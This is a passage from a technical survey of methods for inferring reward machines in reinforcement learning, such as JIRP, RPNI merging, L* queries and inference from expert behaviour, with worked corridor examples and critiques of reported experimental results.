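JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), a method by Xu and colleagues, collects its traces while the agent is learning to act. It keeps a current guess at the machine and a set of counterexamples, which are traces that contradicted earlier guesses. The agent runs an episode using the guessed machine as its memory, and the algorithm compares the rewards received with those the machine outputs. If they differ, the algorithm adds the trace to the set, finds a new minimal machine that fits the whole set, and starts learning a policy for that machine. Otherwise, learning continues with the current machine.

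JIRP learns its policy with Q-learning, a standard method that improves an estimate of each action's value after every step. It keeps a separate table of estimates for each node. After a single step it can update every table, because the machine specifies what reward that step would have earned in every other node. An agent walking to the office without coffee therefore also learns about walking there with coffee, if the guessed machine is right.

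Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, given long enough episodes and an agent that keeps trying every action occasionally. The proof relies on each guess being a smallest machine that fits the traces so far. A machine that fits a larger set of traces also fits any part of it, so the guesses never get smaller as counterexamples accumulate. The true machine fits every trace, so the guesses never get larger than the true machine. There are only finitely many machines up to that size, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current guess, so the guesses must eventually stop changing. If the final guess still gave a wrong reward on some possible sequence of labels, the agent would eventually produce a counterexample. Without minimality, the guesses could keep growing forever, each fitting the past traces but failing on a later one.

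The required episode length is the weak point of the theorem. For an environment with |S| states and a true machine with |U| nodes, it is

2^(|S|+1) · (|U| + 1) − 1

steps. This comes to 47 in the three-cell corridor. One of the paper's own test environments is a grid of 9 by 12 cells, for which the formula gives more than 10³³ steps, whereas the experiments used episodes of 1,000. The bound covers the worst case, and mistakes normally show up much sooner, but at practical episode lengths the proof doesn't apply. The theorem also promises a correct machine only for label sequences that the environment allows.

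Xu and colleagues compared JIRP with two other learners in three simulated settings. One was Q-learning with an extra bit for each label, which recorded whether the agent had ever encountered that label. These bits never switch off, so in the corridor they have the same values for a courier who has just delivered a coffee and one carrying a second coffee. The other was a hierarchical method that learns which subtask to pursue and how to carry it out.

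In the first setting, a car had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection on ordinary roads and never stop on priority roads. JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while both baselines still received almost no reward after two million. On four office tasks, JIRP needed 150,000 steps, while the baselines had reached 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. On four crafting tasks modelled on the game Minecraft, JIRP needed 400,000 steps, while the baselines had reached 50% after 600,000. The machine that JIRP inferred for the car differed from the one the researchers had written, but both gave the same rewards on every label sequence that could occur.

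These results support the general approach more than the theorem. The experiments replaced the exact search with a faster method that does not guarantee a minimal machine, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence proof does not cover this method.

### Merging nodes

The faster method adapts RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), a 1992 algorithm for learning finite automata. It starts with the tree that has one node for each distinct beginning of a trace, then tries to merge nodes one pair at a time. A merge can force others, because a merged node can lead to only one node on each label. If the resulting machine still fits all the traces, the algorithm keeps the merge. Otherwise it undoes the merge and tries another pair.

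For the single trace nOnCnO, the tree is a chain of seven nodes. Suppose the algorithm goes along the chain and always tries to merge each node with the start node first. It can merge the nodes reached by n, nO and nOn, because no rewards clash. It has to keep the node reached by nOnC separate, because merging it with the start node would require an office visit to earn both 0 and 1. The node reached by nOnCn then merges with this separate node, and the last node in the chain merges with the start node. The result is the coffee machine with one transition missing, because C never occurs in the trace when the agent already has coffee.

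The algorithm found the right machine from one trace partly by luck. "Every second O" fits the trace equally well, and the algorithm returned the coffee machine instead only because it tried the start node first. If the true rule had been "every second O", the algorithm would still have returned the coffee machine and needed a counterexample to correct it. Xu and colleagues' version also sends each missing transition to an extra node that the machine never leaves, so an agent that fetched coffee twice would earn nothing under this machine until a trace showed otherwise.

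Merging takes time polynomial in the length of the record. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the algorithm finds a consistent machine but may miss the smallest one. It is guaranteed to find the smallest only if the traces contain enough evidence to rule out every wrong merge.

### When the smallest machine is too small

So far, the agent could see the full state and needed memory only for the reward. The smallest consistent machine can be useless when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. In their cookie domain, an agent moves between a hallway and three rooms and sees only the place it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two at random, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1.

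One of the labels in this domain is "just ate a cookie". A machine with one node that gives a reward of 1 on this label reproduces every reward, so it is consistent and minimal. But its one node doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room the agent has already found empty, and a good policy depends on both.

Neider and colleagues ran into the same problem with a taxi that has to carry a passenger from A to B. One label means "at B with the passenger", and it occurs exactly when the taxi succeeds. The first machine their algorithm inferred gave a reward on that label. It predicted every reward correctly, so no counterexample arose. But it didn't help the taxi learn to drive the passenger there, and the taxi did not reach the optimal reward.

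Toro Icarte and colleagues considered choosing the machine whose best policy earns the most. That would mean working out an optimal policy for every candidate, which seemed too expensive. They decided instead to look for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. They call a machine perfect if, under any policy,

Pr(next observation, reward | full history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, node, action)

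The node of a perfect machine holds everything in the history that helps with prediction. The best policy based on the current observation and this node is provably also the best given the full history. The perfect machine for the cookie domain has four nodes, for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the two rooms", "a cookie in the first room" and "a cookie in the second".

Estimating these probabilities directly would be costly, especially if the observations are images, so their method works with labels. For each node u and label ℓ, let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that ever came next in the traces. The method looks for the machine, with no more than a chosen number of nodes, that minimises

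Σₜ log |N(uₜ, ℓₜ)|

summed over every step of every trace. A machine scores well if few labels can follow each combination of node and label. Rewards play no part in the score. The method fills them in afterwards by averaging the rewards recorded at each node and label.

The corridor with a door, where reaching the office earns 1, shows why this works. Suppose entering the coffee cell presses the button that opens the door. A machine with one node explains all the rewards, but it lets any of C, n and O follow an n. A second n occurs when the agent walks into the shut door and stays where it is. With two nodes, only C or n can follow while the door is shut, and only C or O once it is open. Each step from the middle cell then adds log 2 instead of log 3 to the total that the method minimises, so it selects the two-node machine, which records whether the button has been pressed.

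The score depends only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. If the door were stiff, and opened one time in ten before the agent pressed the button and nine times in ten afterwards, any of C, n and O could follow an n both before and after the press, so a second node would not improve the score. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a button switches off a force that pulls the agent downwards. Pressing it changes the odds of every upward move but makes no new outcome possible, so the machine their method finds may not record the press.

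They searched for machines with Tabu search, which starts from a random machine and repeatedly moves to the best machine that differs in one transition, never returning to a recently visited one. They tested the method in three small grid worlds where moves sometimes went wrong at random. One was the cookie domain. In another, a displayed symbol and arrow indicated where the agent should go. In the third, the agent needed two keys to reach some coffee but could carry only one at a time. They compared the method with four deep learning methods. Three (A3C, ACER and PPO) used recurrent networks as memory, and the fourth, DDQN, received the last ten observations.

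The agents with learned machines came close to the optimal reward in the cookie and symbol domains, while the four rivals made little progress in any of the three domains. In the two-key domain, an agent that shared experience between its machine's nodes did considerably better than one that only added the current node to its input. The comparison favoured the rivals, because the researchers plotted the rivals' best result at each point against the median of 30 runs for their own method, and gave the rivals the labels too. But the rivals were standard implementations from 2019 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about more recent recurrent learners.

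In *Learning Reward Machines*, an extended version published in a journal in 2023, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) report that a local search with repeated restarts consistently finds better machines than Tabu search. They also delete consecutive repetitions of a label from the traces, and the shorter traces lead to better machines for the same computing time. They impose the non-stuttering condition so that the learned machine still works correctly when labels repeat. However, if repetitions carry information, the method can no longer find the best machine.

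### Separate machines for reward and movement

A machine chosen to predict observations also records history that affects the surroundings but not the reward. In the corridor with a door, the best-scoring machine has two nodes even though the reward does not depend on history.

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, infer two machines. One is an ordinary reward machine. The other, a transition machine, also changes node as it reads labels, but it outputs the next observation instead of a reward. The agent acts on the current observation and the current node of each machine. Because one machine explains only rewards and the other only observations, the observer can again look for the smallest machine of each kind that fits.

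In one example, an agent earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after it has visited a toilet, and the toilet is in a locked room that needs a key. The smallest reward machine has two nodes, for "toilet visited" and "toilet not visited". It doesn't track the key, because the key affects where the agent can go but not what it earns. The transition machine tracks the key instead.

The order of inference matters because Wu and colleagues attach each reward to an observation and an action, not to the place where the agent ends up. Suppose entering the locked room earned a reward of 1. Going up from the corridor would then earn 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the reward would seem to depend on history, even though only the lock does. To avoid this, the method infers the transition machine first, adds its node to every observation in the record, and then infers the reward machine.

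Both inferences use an adapted form of RPNI. Two preparatory steps shorten the traces. One removes observation-action pairs that always produce the same output, and the other removes labels already known never to move the machine to another node, such as "no event". Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every node, use every transition, and contain directly conflicting outputs for any two histories that lead to different nodes. The last requirement is demanding, but they note that the algorithm often succeeds on traces that don't fully meet it.

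They compared running times with an approach based on hidden Markov models and with Hyde and Santos's method, which uses integer linear programming:

| Grid | Separate machines, by merging | Hidden Markov models | Integer linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 104 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The gain in speed is large, although Hyde and Santos designed their method for the harder case without supplied labels. Wu and colleagues left out the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, arguing that the running time and quality of a local search depend on its settings.

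A test on a 25 × 25 grid shows how much the separation contributes. From 1,000 traces, the full method found a transition machine with seven nodes and a reward machine with two, in about seven minutes. When the researchers left out the step that adds the transition machine's node to the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 nodes and the run took seven and a half hours. Still omitting that step, they got a reward machine with 15 nodes from 10,000 traces, so more data reduced the confusion between reward and surroundings but did not remove it. A Q-learning agent that used the two small machines as memory learned the optimal policy on this grid.

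The method works only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same underlying state always has the same result. Wu and colleagues suggest extending it with probabilistic automata.

### Noisy rewards

Requiring the machine to match the record exactly causes problems if the rewards vary randomly. For example, if the courier's fee for a delivery is sometimes 0.9 and sometimes 1.1, two traces with identical labels may show different rewards, and no reward machine fits both. Even if no two traces have the same labels, a machine that fits them all has to use extra nodes to account for the random differences.

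Corazza, Gavran and Neider deal with this in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* by letting each transition give a reward drawn from a probability distribution. They assume that the observer knows a bound ε on how far a reward can fall from the middle of its range, perhaps from the stated accuracy of a sensor. A machine then fits a trace if every recorded reward lies within ε of the machine's expected reward at that step. The logical encoding hardly changes. In place of the variables o(p, ℓ, r) there is a real number o(p, ℓ) for each node and label, and the last constraint becomes

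x(λ, p) → |o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

When a trace contradicts the current guess, the algorithm first checks whether adjusting the expected rewards is enough to repair the guess. If not, it searches for a new arrangement of nodes. It then re-estimates the expected rewards from all the recorded traces that fit the guess.

The looser test can miss a real difference. Suppose a delivery earns a random reward between 0 and 1 and an empty-handed visit earns exactly 0. The bound ε is then 0.5, and a one-node machine with an expected reward of 0.5 at the office fits every trace the agent could produce, so the algorithm would never learn that the reward depends on having coffee. Corazza and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no interval of width 2ε covers two reward distributions with different means. Under that assumption, they prove that the algorithm converges to a machine with the correct expected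 rewards, which is enough to determine the optimal policy.

They tested it on two tasks, with ten runs per method. In the first, an agent had to find equipment, mine ore and sell it at a fluctuating price. In the second, it had to plant, water, harvest and sell a crop. JIRP timed out on both because it kept inferring larger machines to explain the noise. A simpler remedy was to replay each surprising trace and average the rewards. This worked more slowly on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where traces seldom repeated. Without the noise, all three methods performed equally well.

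Errors in the labels are a separate problem. If a sensor sometimes reports coffee when there is none, the machine receives the wrong input and may be in the wrong node for the rest of the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed this problem as unsolved in 2019, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) is one of the later papers that address it.

### Advice that may be wrong

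An observer often knows something about the task before seeing any traces. Neider and colleagues built AdvisoRL, a version of JIRP that takes this knowledge as advice. Each piece of advice is an automaton that accepts or rejects histories. Only accepted histories can earn a positive reward, but acceptance doesn't guarantee one or determine its size. Extra constraints in the formula run the advice alongside the machine and forbid a positive reward wherever the advice rejects the history.

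In the corridor, the advice might be "no reward before the first visit to C". Together with the single trace nOnCnO, it leaves 4 of the 64 ways to connect two nodes, the same 4 that remained after three traces without advice. The advice excludes "every second O", which would reward an agent that never visited the coffee machine. It also excludes the machines that flip on every n, because they would reward an agent for starting in the office.

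AdvisoRL discards a piece of advice as soon as the agent earns a positive reward that the advice had ruled out, so it is still guaranteed to converge even if some advice is bad. But until then, the guessed machine gives no reward for the behaviour that would reveal the mistake, so the agent may have to find that behaviour by random exploration.

Neider and colleagues tested the method on an office task that required visiting b, then d, then b again, and finally g. Each piece of advice named the first few of these steps, and the figures come from 30 runs:

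| Advice | Training steps (median) | Time spent inferring machines (median) | Machines inferred (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149.0 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Advice about the early steps helped most. When the researchers named only the final goal, g, the agent needed fewer training steps than with no advice, but inference took longer. They suggest that naming the goal without its intermediate steps may be counterproductive, because the algorithm collected many more counterexamples.

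Advice also helped the agent succeed in the taxi task. The researchers advised that a reward requires an earlier visit to A after the passenger has left it. This is true, but the recorded rewards alone would never have led the algorithm to include it. With the advice, the algorithm added a node that tracked whether the taxi had picked up the passenger, and the agent reached the optimal reward. Neider and colleagues report that the algorithm quickly dropped incorrect advice and still found the optimal policy, but they give no figures for the time lost.

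## Learning the reward by asking questions

The methods so far work with whatever traces the agent produces. To rule out a reward on every second office visit, for example, the learner had to wait for a trace such as nOnO. If it could choose label sequences, it could try nOnO straight away.

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a given sequence. For a reward machine, the learner would instead ask what reward a given label sequence earns. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposed machine and the true one differ. Angluin proved that a learner with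 such a teacher identifies the automaton exactly. Membership queries alone would not be enough, because infinitely many machines agree with any finite set of answers.

### The observation table

L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the reward for the continuation's last label when the continuation follows the history. The learner keeps a set of core histories, which at first contains only the empty history. It fills in a row for each core history and for each core history followed by one more label. The table is closed if each of these longer histories has the same row as some core history.

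For the coffee task, the columns start as the single labels n, O and C. The empty history earns 0 on all three, and so do the histories n and O. But the history C earns 1 on O, which matches no core history, so the table is not closed. L* makes C a core history and fills in rows for C followed by each label:

| History | then n | then O | then C | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty (core) | 0 | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
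| C (core) | 0 | 1 | 0 | u₁ |
| n | 0 | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| C, n | 0 | 1 | 0 | u₁ |
| C, O | 0 | 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| C, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | u₁ |

The table is now closed, so the learner can build a machine from it. Each distinct row among the core histories becomes a node, and the longer histories give the transitions. For example, the row for C, O equals the row for the empty history, so reading O in u₁ leads back to u₀. The result is the coffee machine, which the teacher accepts. The learner needs to ask about only 15 sequences to fill the 21 cells, because the answer for a long sequence includes the rewards for its prefixes.

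If two histories have different rows, some continuation earns different rewards after them, so they cannot lead to the same node. Every node in the hypothesis is therefore necessary, and the final machine is minimal.

L* needs a counterexample to learn a harder task. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for delivering two coffees at a time, so it must visit C twice before each delivery. At first every row contains only zeros, so the table is closed and the first hypothesis has one node and never gives a reward. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample C, C, O, and L* makes this sequence and its beginnings core histories. The rows for the empty history and for C are still the same, but adding another C to each gives two histories whose rows differ. A table with such a pair is called inconsistent. L* repairs it by adding the continuation "C, O" as a column. This continuation earns 0 after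 the empty history and 1 after C, so their rows now differ. The next hypothesis has three nodes and is correct.

Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one node, so it proposes at most N − 1 wrong hypotheses when learning a machine with N nodes. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) cites a bound on the order of k² + kmN² queries for k labels and counterexamples of at most m labels. This is polynomial, whereas finding a minimal machine for a fixed set of traces is NP-complete. The two results are compatible because L* chooses its own traces and has a teacher who finds its mistakes.

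### Making the environment produce the queried sequence

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such teacher. Dohmen, Topper and colleagues point out in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the agent can learn the reward for a sequence only by making that sequence happen, and that nothing in the environment can confirm a complete hypothesis.

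Some sequences are impossible. In the three-cell corridor, the agent cannot step directly from the coffee machine to the office, so it can never produce the sequence C, O. Even if it can start in any cell, it cannot produce 7 of the 15 sequences that the table needs. When movement is random, the agent may also fail to produce a possible sequence.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues address this in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can recognise uneventful cells, which never move the machine and always give the same default reward. In the corridor, the agent could then answer a query about C, O by walking C, n, O. The table would need only six sequences of C's and O's, all of them possible.

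To produce a queried sequence, their method builds an MDP whose states are pairs (s, i), where s is the environment state and i is the number of queried labels the agent has produced so far. If the agent produces a wrong label, it returns to the start and tries again. A planner then computes how to reach the end of the sequence, with one of two aims.

The first aim is to maximise the probability α that a single attempt succeeds. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The second aim, used in the experiments, is to minimise the expected number of steps to success, including resets. These aims can conflict. Suppose a short route takes two steps and succeeds half the time, while a long one takes 20 steps and succeeds nine times in ten. The first aim selects the long route. If a failure shows only at the end of the route and a reset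 takes one step, the short route needs 5 steps on average and the long one about 22, so the second aim selects the short route.

The method depends on being able to reset the agent and the reward machine at any time. Rens, Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible. For example, a courier who has delivered the wrong parcel usually can't start again from before the delivery.

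### Doing without an exact equivalence query

An observer can replace an equivalence query by testing the hypothesis on a prepared set of sequences. Rens and Raskin note that a finite set can be enough if the observer knows a limit on the number of nodes. In the later framework, the agent instead acts on its current hypothesis and treats any unexpected reward as a counterexample.

This can leave part of the rule undiscovered. Suppose the office also gives a reward of 5 for tea, but the agent has learned only about coffee. It delivers coffee every four steps, earns the expected average of 0.25 per step, and never sees a surprising reward. Rens, Raskin and colleagues therefore ask a domain expert for an average reward that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best plan under the current hypothesis has a lower expected average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.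 In this example, an expert value of 0.5 would trigger that random search.

They prove that an agent following the best plan for its hypothesis will, with probability 1, either earn the average reward the hypothesis predicts in the long run or find a counterexample. They also prove that if the expert's value is achievable, the agent will eventually have a hypothesis that predicts at least that value. Both guarantees can hold even if the final machine is incorrect. If the expert sets the value too low, the agent may settle for an incomplete rule, and if the value is too high, the agent will keep searching forever.

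They tested the framework in three small grid worlds where each move failed 5% of the time. In one, the agent had to get a treasure map, then equipment or a guide, and then the treasure, before selling the treasure. In another, a robot asked the occupants of two offices whether they wanted mail or a doughnut and had to bring the right item to the right person. The third had a more abstract rule based on two events, a and b.

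| World | Optimal average reward | Expert's value | Membership queries | Counterexamples while exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure map | 9.884 | 9 | 835 | 509 |
| Office deliveries | 0.383 | 0.3 | 6,060 | 152 |
| Events a and b | 0.1624 | 0.15 | 850 | 248 |

The framework learned the correct machine in each world. In the office world, its machine was smaller than the one the researchers had written, which contained two pairs of equivalent nodes. The counterexample counts are puzzlingly high, since L* should need fewer counterexamples than the machine has nodes, and these machines are small enough to draw in a figure. The counts probably include something other than rejected hypotheses.

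The framework also earned far more reward than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. The network's input included how often each event had occurred but not the order, so the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks with better memory. The Q-network also lacked the transition probabilities that the framework used for planning.

### Reinforcement learning in place of the teacher

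In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption that the agent knows how the environment behaves. Their method, AFRAI-RL, learns by trial and error how to produce each queried sequence. It builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent reaches the next label in the query, and runs Q-learning on that machine. It keeps a separate set of action values for the real task.

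AFRAI-RL phrases its membership queries as yes-or-no questions, such as "does C, O earn 0, 1?" If the agent observes different rewards, the answer is no. If the agent fails to produce the sequence within a set number of episodes (500 in the experiments), the method records a provisional no and corrects the table if the sequence turns up later. Provisional answers can temporarily create false nodes, but the limit means the method doesn't keep trying an impossible query indefinitely.

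To answer an equivalence query, the agent learns to act under the current hypothesis until it receives a reward that the hypothesis did not predict. Xu and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, but their proof requires the same impractically long episodes as the proof for JIRP. The experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps.

They compared AFRAI-RL with JIRP using exact search, with Toro Icarte and colleagues' method for learning reward machines, and with PPO2, a standard deep learning method that received a history of past states. Each result comes from ten runs:

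| Task | AFRAI-RL converged after | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 0.2 million steps | none within 1 million |
| Office: b, c, a, repeated | 1.8 million steps | none within 2 million |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million steps | JIRP after 4.5 million, the others not within 6 million |
| Minecraft: build a hammer | 190,000 steps | none within 400,000 |
| Minecraft: build a spear | 170,000 steps | none within 250,000 |

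The paper claims that AFRAI-RL converges at least 88.8% faster than any rival. But on the one task where a rival also converged, AFRAI-RL needed 4.0 million steps and the rival needed 4.5 million, a difference of about 11%. Asking questions clearly helped on the other four tasks, though the comparison left out the faster version of JIRP, which merges nodes.

### Rewards that are random and depend on history

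L* as described requires each sequence to earn the same rewards every time. Dohmen and colleagues give an example where this fails: a coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and makes weak coffee, which the office rejects, so the delivery earns 0. This variation differs from a fee that fluctuates around a fixed average, because what happens at the coffee machine determines the reward for a later step.

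Dohmen and colleagues represent such a task with a probabilistic reward machine. A label may lead from one node to several others, each with its own probability, and every transition gives a fixed reward. For example, reading C without coffee leads to a "good coffee" node with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" node with probability 0.1. They show that making the malfunction part of the environment, to keep the reward machine deterministic, can require an exponentially larger model.

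Their version of L* uses histories of labels and rewards, and each cell counts how often each reward occurred. Two cells differ if, for some reward, its observed frequencies p and p′ satisfy

|p − p′| > √(½ ln(2/c)) · (1/√N + 1/√N′)

where N and N′ are the numbers of samples in the cells. They recommend setting c to 1/M³, where M is the total number of samples so far. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability.

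The test needs more samples when the difference is small. With 12,000 samples in total, the learner needs about 72 in each cell to tell an office visit that is rewarded 90% of the time from one that is never rewarded, but nearly 5,800 in each to tell 90% from 80%. Similarity is also no longer transitive, because one history may be statistically indistinguishable from two others that clearly differ from each other. The algorithm therefore picks a representative for each group of similar histories and compares the rest with it.

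A history of labels and rewards identifies the current node only if the reward shows which branch the machine took. Dohmen and colleagues call a machine with this property reward-deterministic. The weak-coffee machine as described lacks the property, because both branches give 0 when the agent reads C. An equivalent machine has it if the quality of the coffee stays undecided until delivery, when the machine branches and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Dohmen and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges in the limit. The rewards must come from a finite set of values, so the method cannot handle continuous noise in the reward.

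### Combining queries with demonstrations

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L* to find the stages of a task and IRL to learn a reward within each stage. The learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, and a demonstrator tries to carry it out and reports whether the environment counted the task as complete. An impossible sequence counts as a no. If the answer is yes, the demonstrator also provides several demonstrations of that sequence.

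L* builds an accept-or-reject automaton from these answers. A neural network then learns a reward that depends on the agent's surroundings, the automaton's node and the action. It is trained to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the softmax rule. The method tests the resulting policy in simulation and stops learning if the policy completes the task often enough. Otherwise, it searches for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and returns it to L* as a counterexample.

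The test environment was a simulated landscape of buildings, trees, barrels and stones, over which an aerial vehicle had to visit regions in a given order. Memarian and colleagues compared three learners on three tasks. One was ordinary deep IRL, whose reward depends only on the present state. Another added four memory bits, each recording whether the vehicle had visited one type of region. In ten new landscapes, the average success rates were as follows:

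| Learner | First task | Third task |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton learned with L* | 95% | 96% |
| Four memory bits | 93% | 11% |
| No memory | 0.2% | 0.3% |

On the second task, the learner with memory bits achieved 89% and the memoryless learner 2%. Given the argument about Markovian rewards, we would expect memoryless IRL to fail almost completely. But these tasks are severe tests, because doing things in the wrong order could make the whole attempt fail.

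The third task was to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any deviation meant failure. Memarian and colleagues attribute the memory bits' poor result to the repeated visit to the buildings. That explanation seems incomplete, because the bits do distinguish all the stages before completion, with the number set rising from none to four. But the bits don't change when the vehicle returns to a place at the wrong time, so they don't record the failure if it passes over the buildings again on its way to the barrels.

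The method found the correct automaton for all three tasks within three rounds. An intermediate automaton for the third task accepted the right sequence but wrongly allowed the vehicle to start again after a mistake. Successful demonstrations alone would not have exposed this error, because they contain no mistakes.

### Whether the answers give the reward away

In the methods that learn from the environment's own rewards, the teacher's answers supply the reward for individual sequences, but the learner still has to infer the rule. It cannot tell from the reward for C, O what C, C, O earns, so it has to work out which histories to treat alike. These methods use the same kind of evidence as those that learn from recorded rewards, but they choose which sequences to try.

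The objection is stronger against equivalence queries. To answer one exactly, a teacher would need to know the rule already or have some other way to check the proposed machine on every sequence. None of these methods has such a teacher in practice. They wait for a reward the machine did not predict, or stop when performance is good enough, so they may end with a machine that is wrong about behaviour the agent never tries.

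It also limits what Memarian and colleagues' results show about inference from behaviour. Their environment reports whether each sequence completes the task, which amounts to a reward for the whole trace. The stages therefore come from these reports, and the demonstrations only shape the reward within each stage. A demonstrator who preferred pacing to delivering coffee would still produce the coffee automaton, as long as they carried out the queries honestly.

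A human teacher might be able to judge individual sequences without being able to state the rule, and the answers would then provide information that nobody had written down. But the office world required 6,060 membership queries, far more than most people would answer by hand. Queries can also be about behaviour instead of reward. In Shehab and colleagues' active method, the learner queries what an expert would do after a given history.

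## Inferring the specification when only behaviour is seen

An observer who never sees a reward can still compare which way the courier turns in the middle cell after different histories. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use this idea to recover a reward machine from only an expert's behaviour and the labels. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) point out in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* that methods that don't use an expert have instead assumed access to the reward function.

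### Different behaviour in the same place

The method assumes that the expert knows which node the machine is in and follows a fixed policy π(a | s, u). The observer can't see the node, so they have to describe the expert's behaviour in terms of the state and the labels so far. Shehab and colleagues call this description the prefix tree policy:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u₀, σ))

Here σ is the sequence of labels so far, including the label of the current state, and δᵤ*(u₀, σ) is the node that the machine reaches after reading σ. The sequences form a tree because each one branches into its possible continuations. The depth-l restriction of the policy covers only sequences of at most l labels.

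For the corridor's expert with λ = 0.1, the entries for the middle cell begin as follows:

| Labels so far | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|
| n | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| O, n | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| C, n | 0.4% | 99.6% |

By this formula, if two label sequences are followed by different action probabilities in the same state, they must lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. The table contains two. The sequence C, n must lead to a different node from n, and also from O, n.

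The observer can tell two nodes apart only by comparing the expert's behaviour in the same state. The sequences C and O lead to different nodes of the coffee machine, but they end in different cells, so a difference in the expert's next move could be due to the cells alone. Matching behaviour in the same state doesn't show that two sequences lead to the same node, because an expert may act alike in different nodes. In one of the paper's block-stacking tasks, the expert acts at random both after finishing the job and after ruining it.

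This argument doesn't require the expert to be good at the task, so the agent that merely likes pacing would produce the same negative examples as the courier. At this stage, the observer is learning what the agent remembers and acts on. The observer assumes that the agent pursues a reward only later, when assigning reward values.

### From negative examples to a machine

Shehab and colleagues use a SAT solver for the search, as Xu and colleagues did when rewards were recorded. The variable b(i, k, j) is true if label k takes the machine from node i to node j. The solver finds only the nodes and the transitions between them, so there are no variables for rewards yet.

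As before, each node and label must have exactly one next node, and the observer can add the non-stuttering assumption. The remaining constraints come from the negative examples. For each label k, the variables form a matrix B_k, with a row for each present node and a column for each next node. The vector e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0) marks the starting node. For a sequence σ of labels k₁, …, k_l, the product

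v(σ) = B_{k_l}ᵀ ⋯ B_{k₁}ᵀ e₁

has a single 1, in the position of the node that the machine reaches. The coffee machine, for example, has v(n) = (1, 0) and v(C, n) = (0, 1). Every negative example {σ, σ′} adds the requirement that these vectors never have a 1 in the same position:

v(σ) ∧ v(σ′) = (0, …, 0)

The search again starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution. A single negative example rules out a one-node machine, because that machine sends every sequence to the same node.

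In the corridor, the search fails at one node and succeeds at two. How many two-node machines survive depends on how long a history the observer takes into account:

| Depth | Histories ending in the middle cell | Negative examples | Ways left to connect two nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 56 | 2 |

The three machines left at depth 3 are the coffee machine, a version in which coffee never runs out, and a machine that switches to its other node on every n. The second fails at depth 4. After C, n, O, n the courier turns left to fetch another coffee, whereas after C, n it turned right, so the delivery must have changed the node. With rewarded traces, the observer needed to see an unrewarded visit to the office to learn this, but here the courier's next turn is enough.

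Observing more behaviour in this corridor cannot rule out the flipping machine. The corridor has only one empty cell, so the agent never reads n twice in a row, and the machine always flips back in time. The non-stuttering assumption excludes this machine from the start.

### Assigning the rewards

Once the solver has found the nodes and transitions, the observer builds the product of this machine with the environment and copies the expert's behaviour into it. The observer gives each pair (s, u) of state and node the action probabilities that the expert showed in s after any sequence leading to u. These probabilities can't conflict, because the constraints require sequences followed by different behaviour to lead to different nodes.

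What remains is an ordinary IRL problem on the product, with the extra condition that the reward may depend only on the node and the next label. Shehab and colleagues solve it with a method they published in 2024. Under the softmax rule, λ log π(a | s, u) equals Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u). Writing out Q gives one linear equation for each state, node and action:

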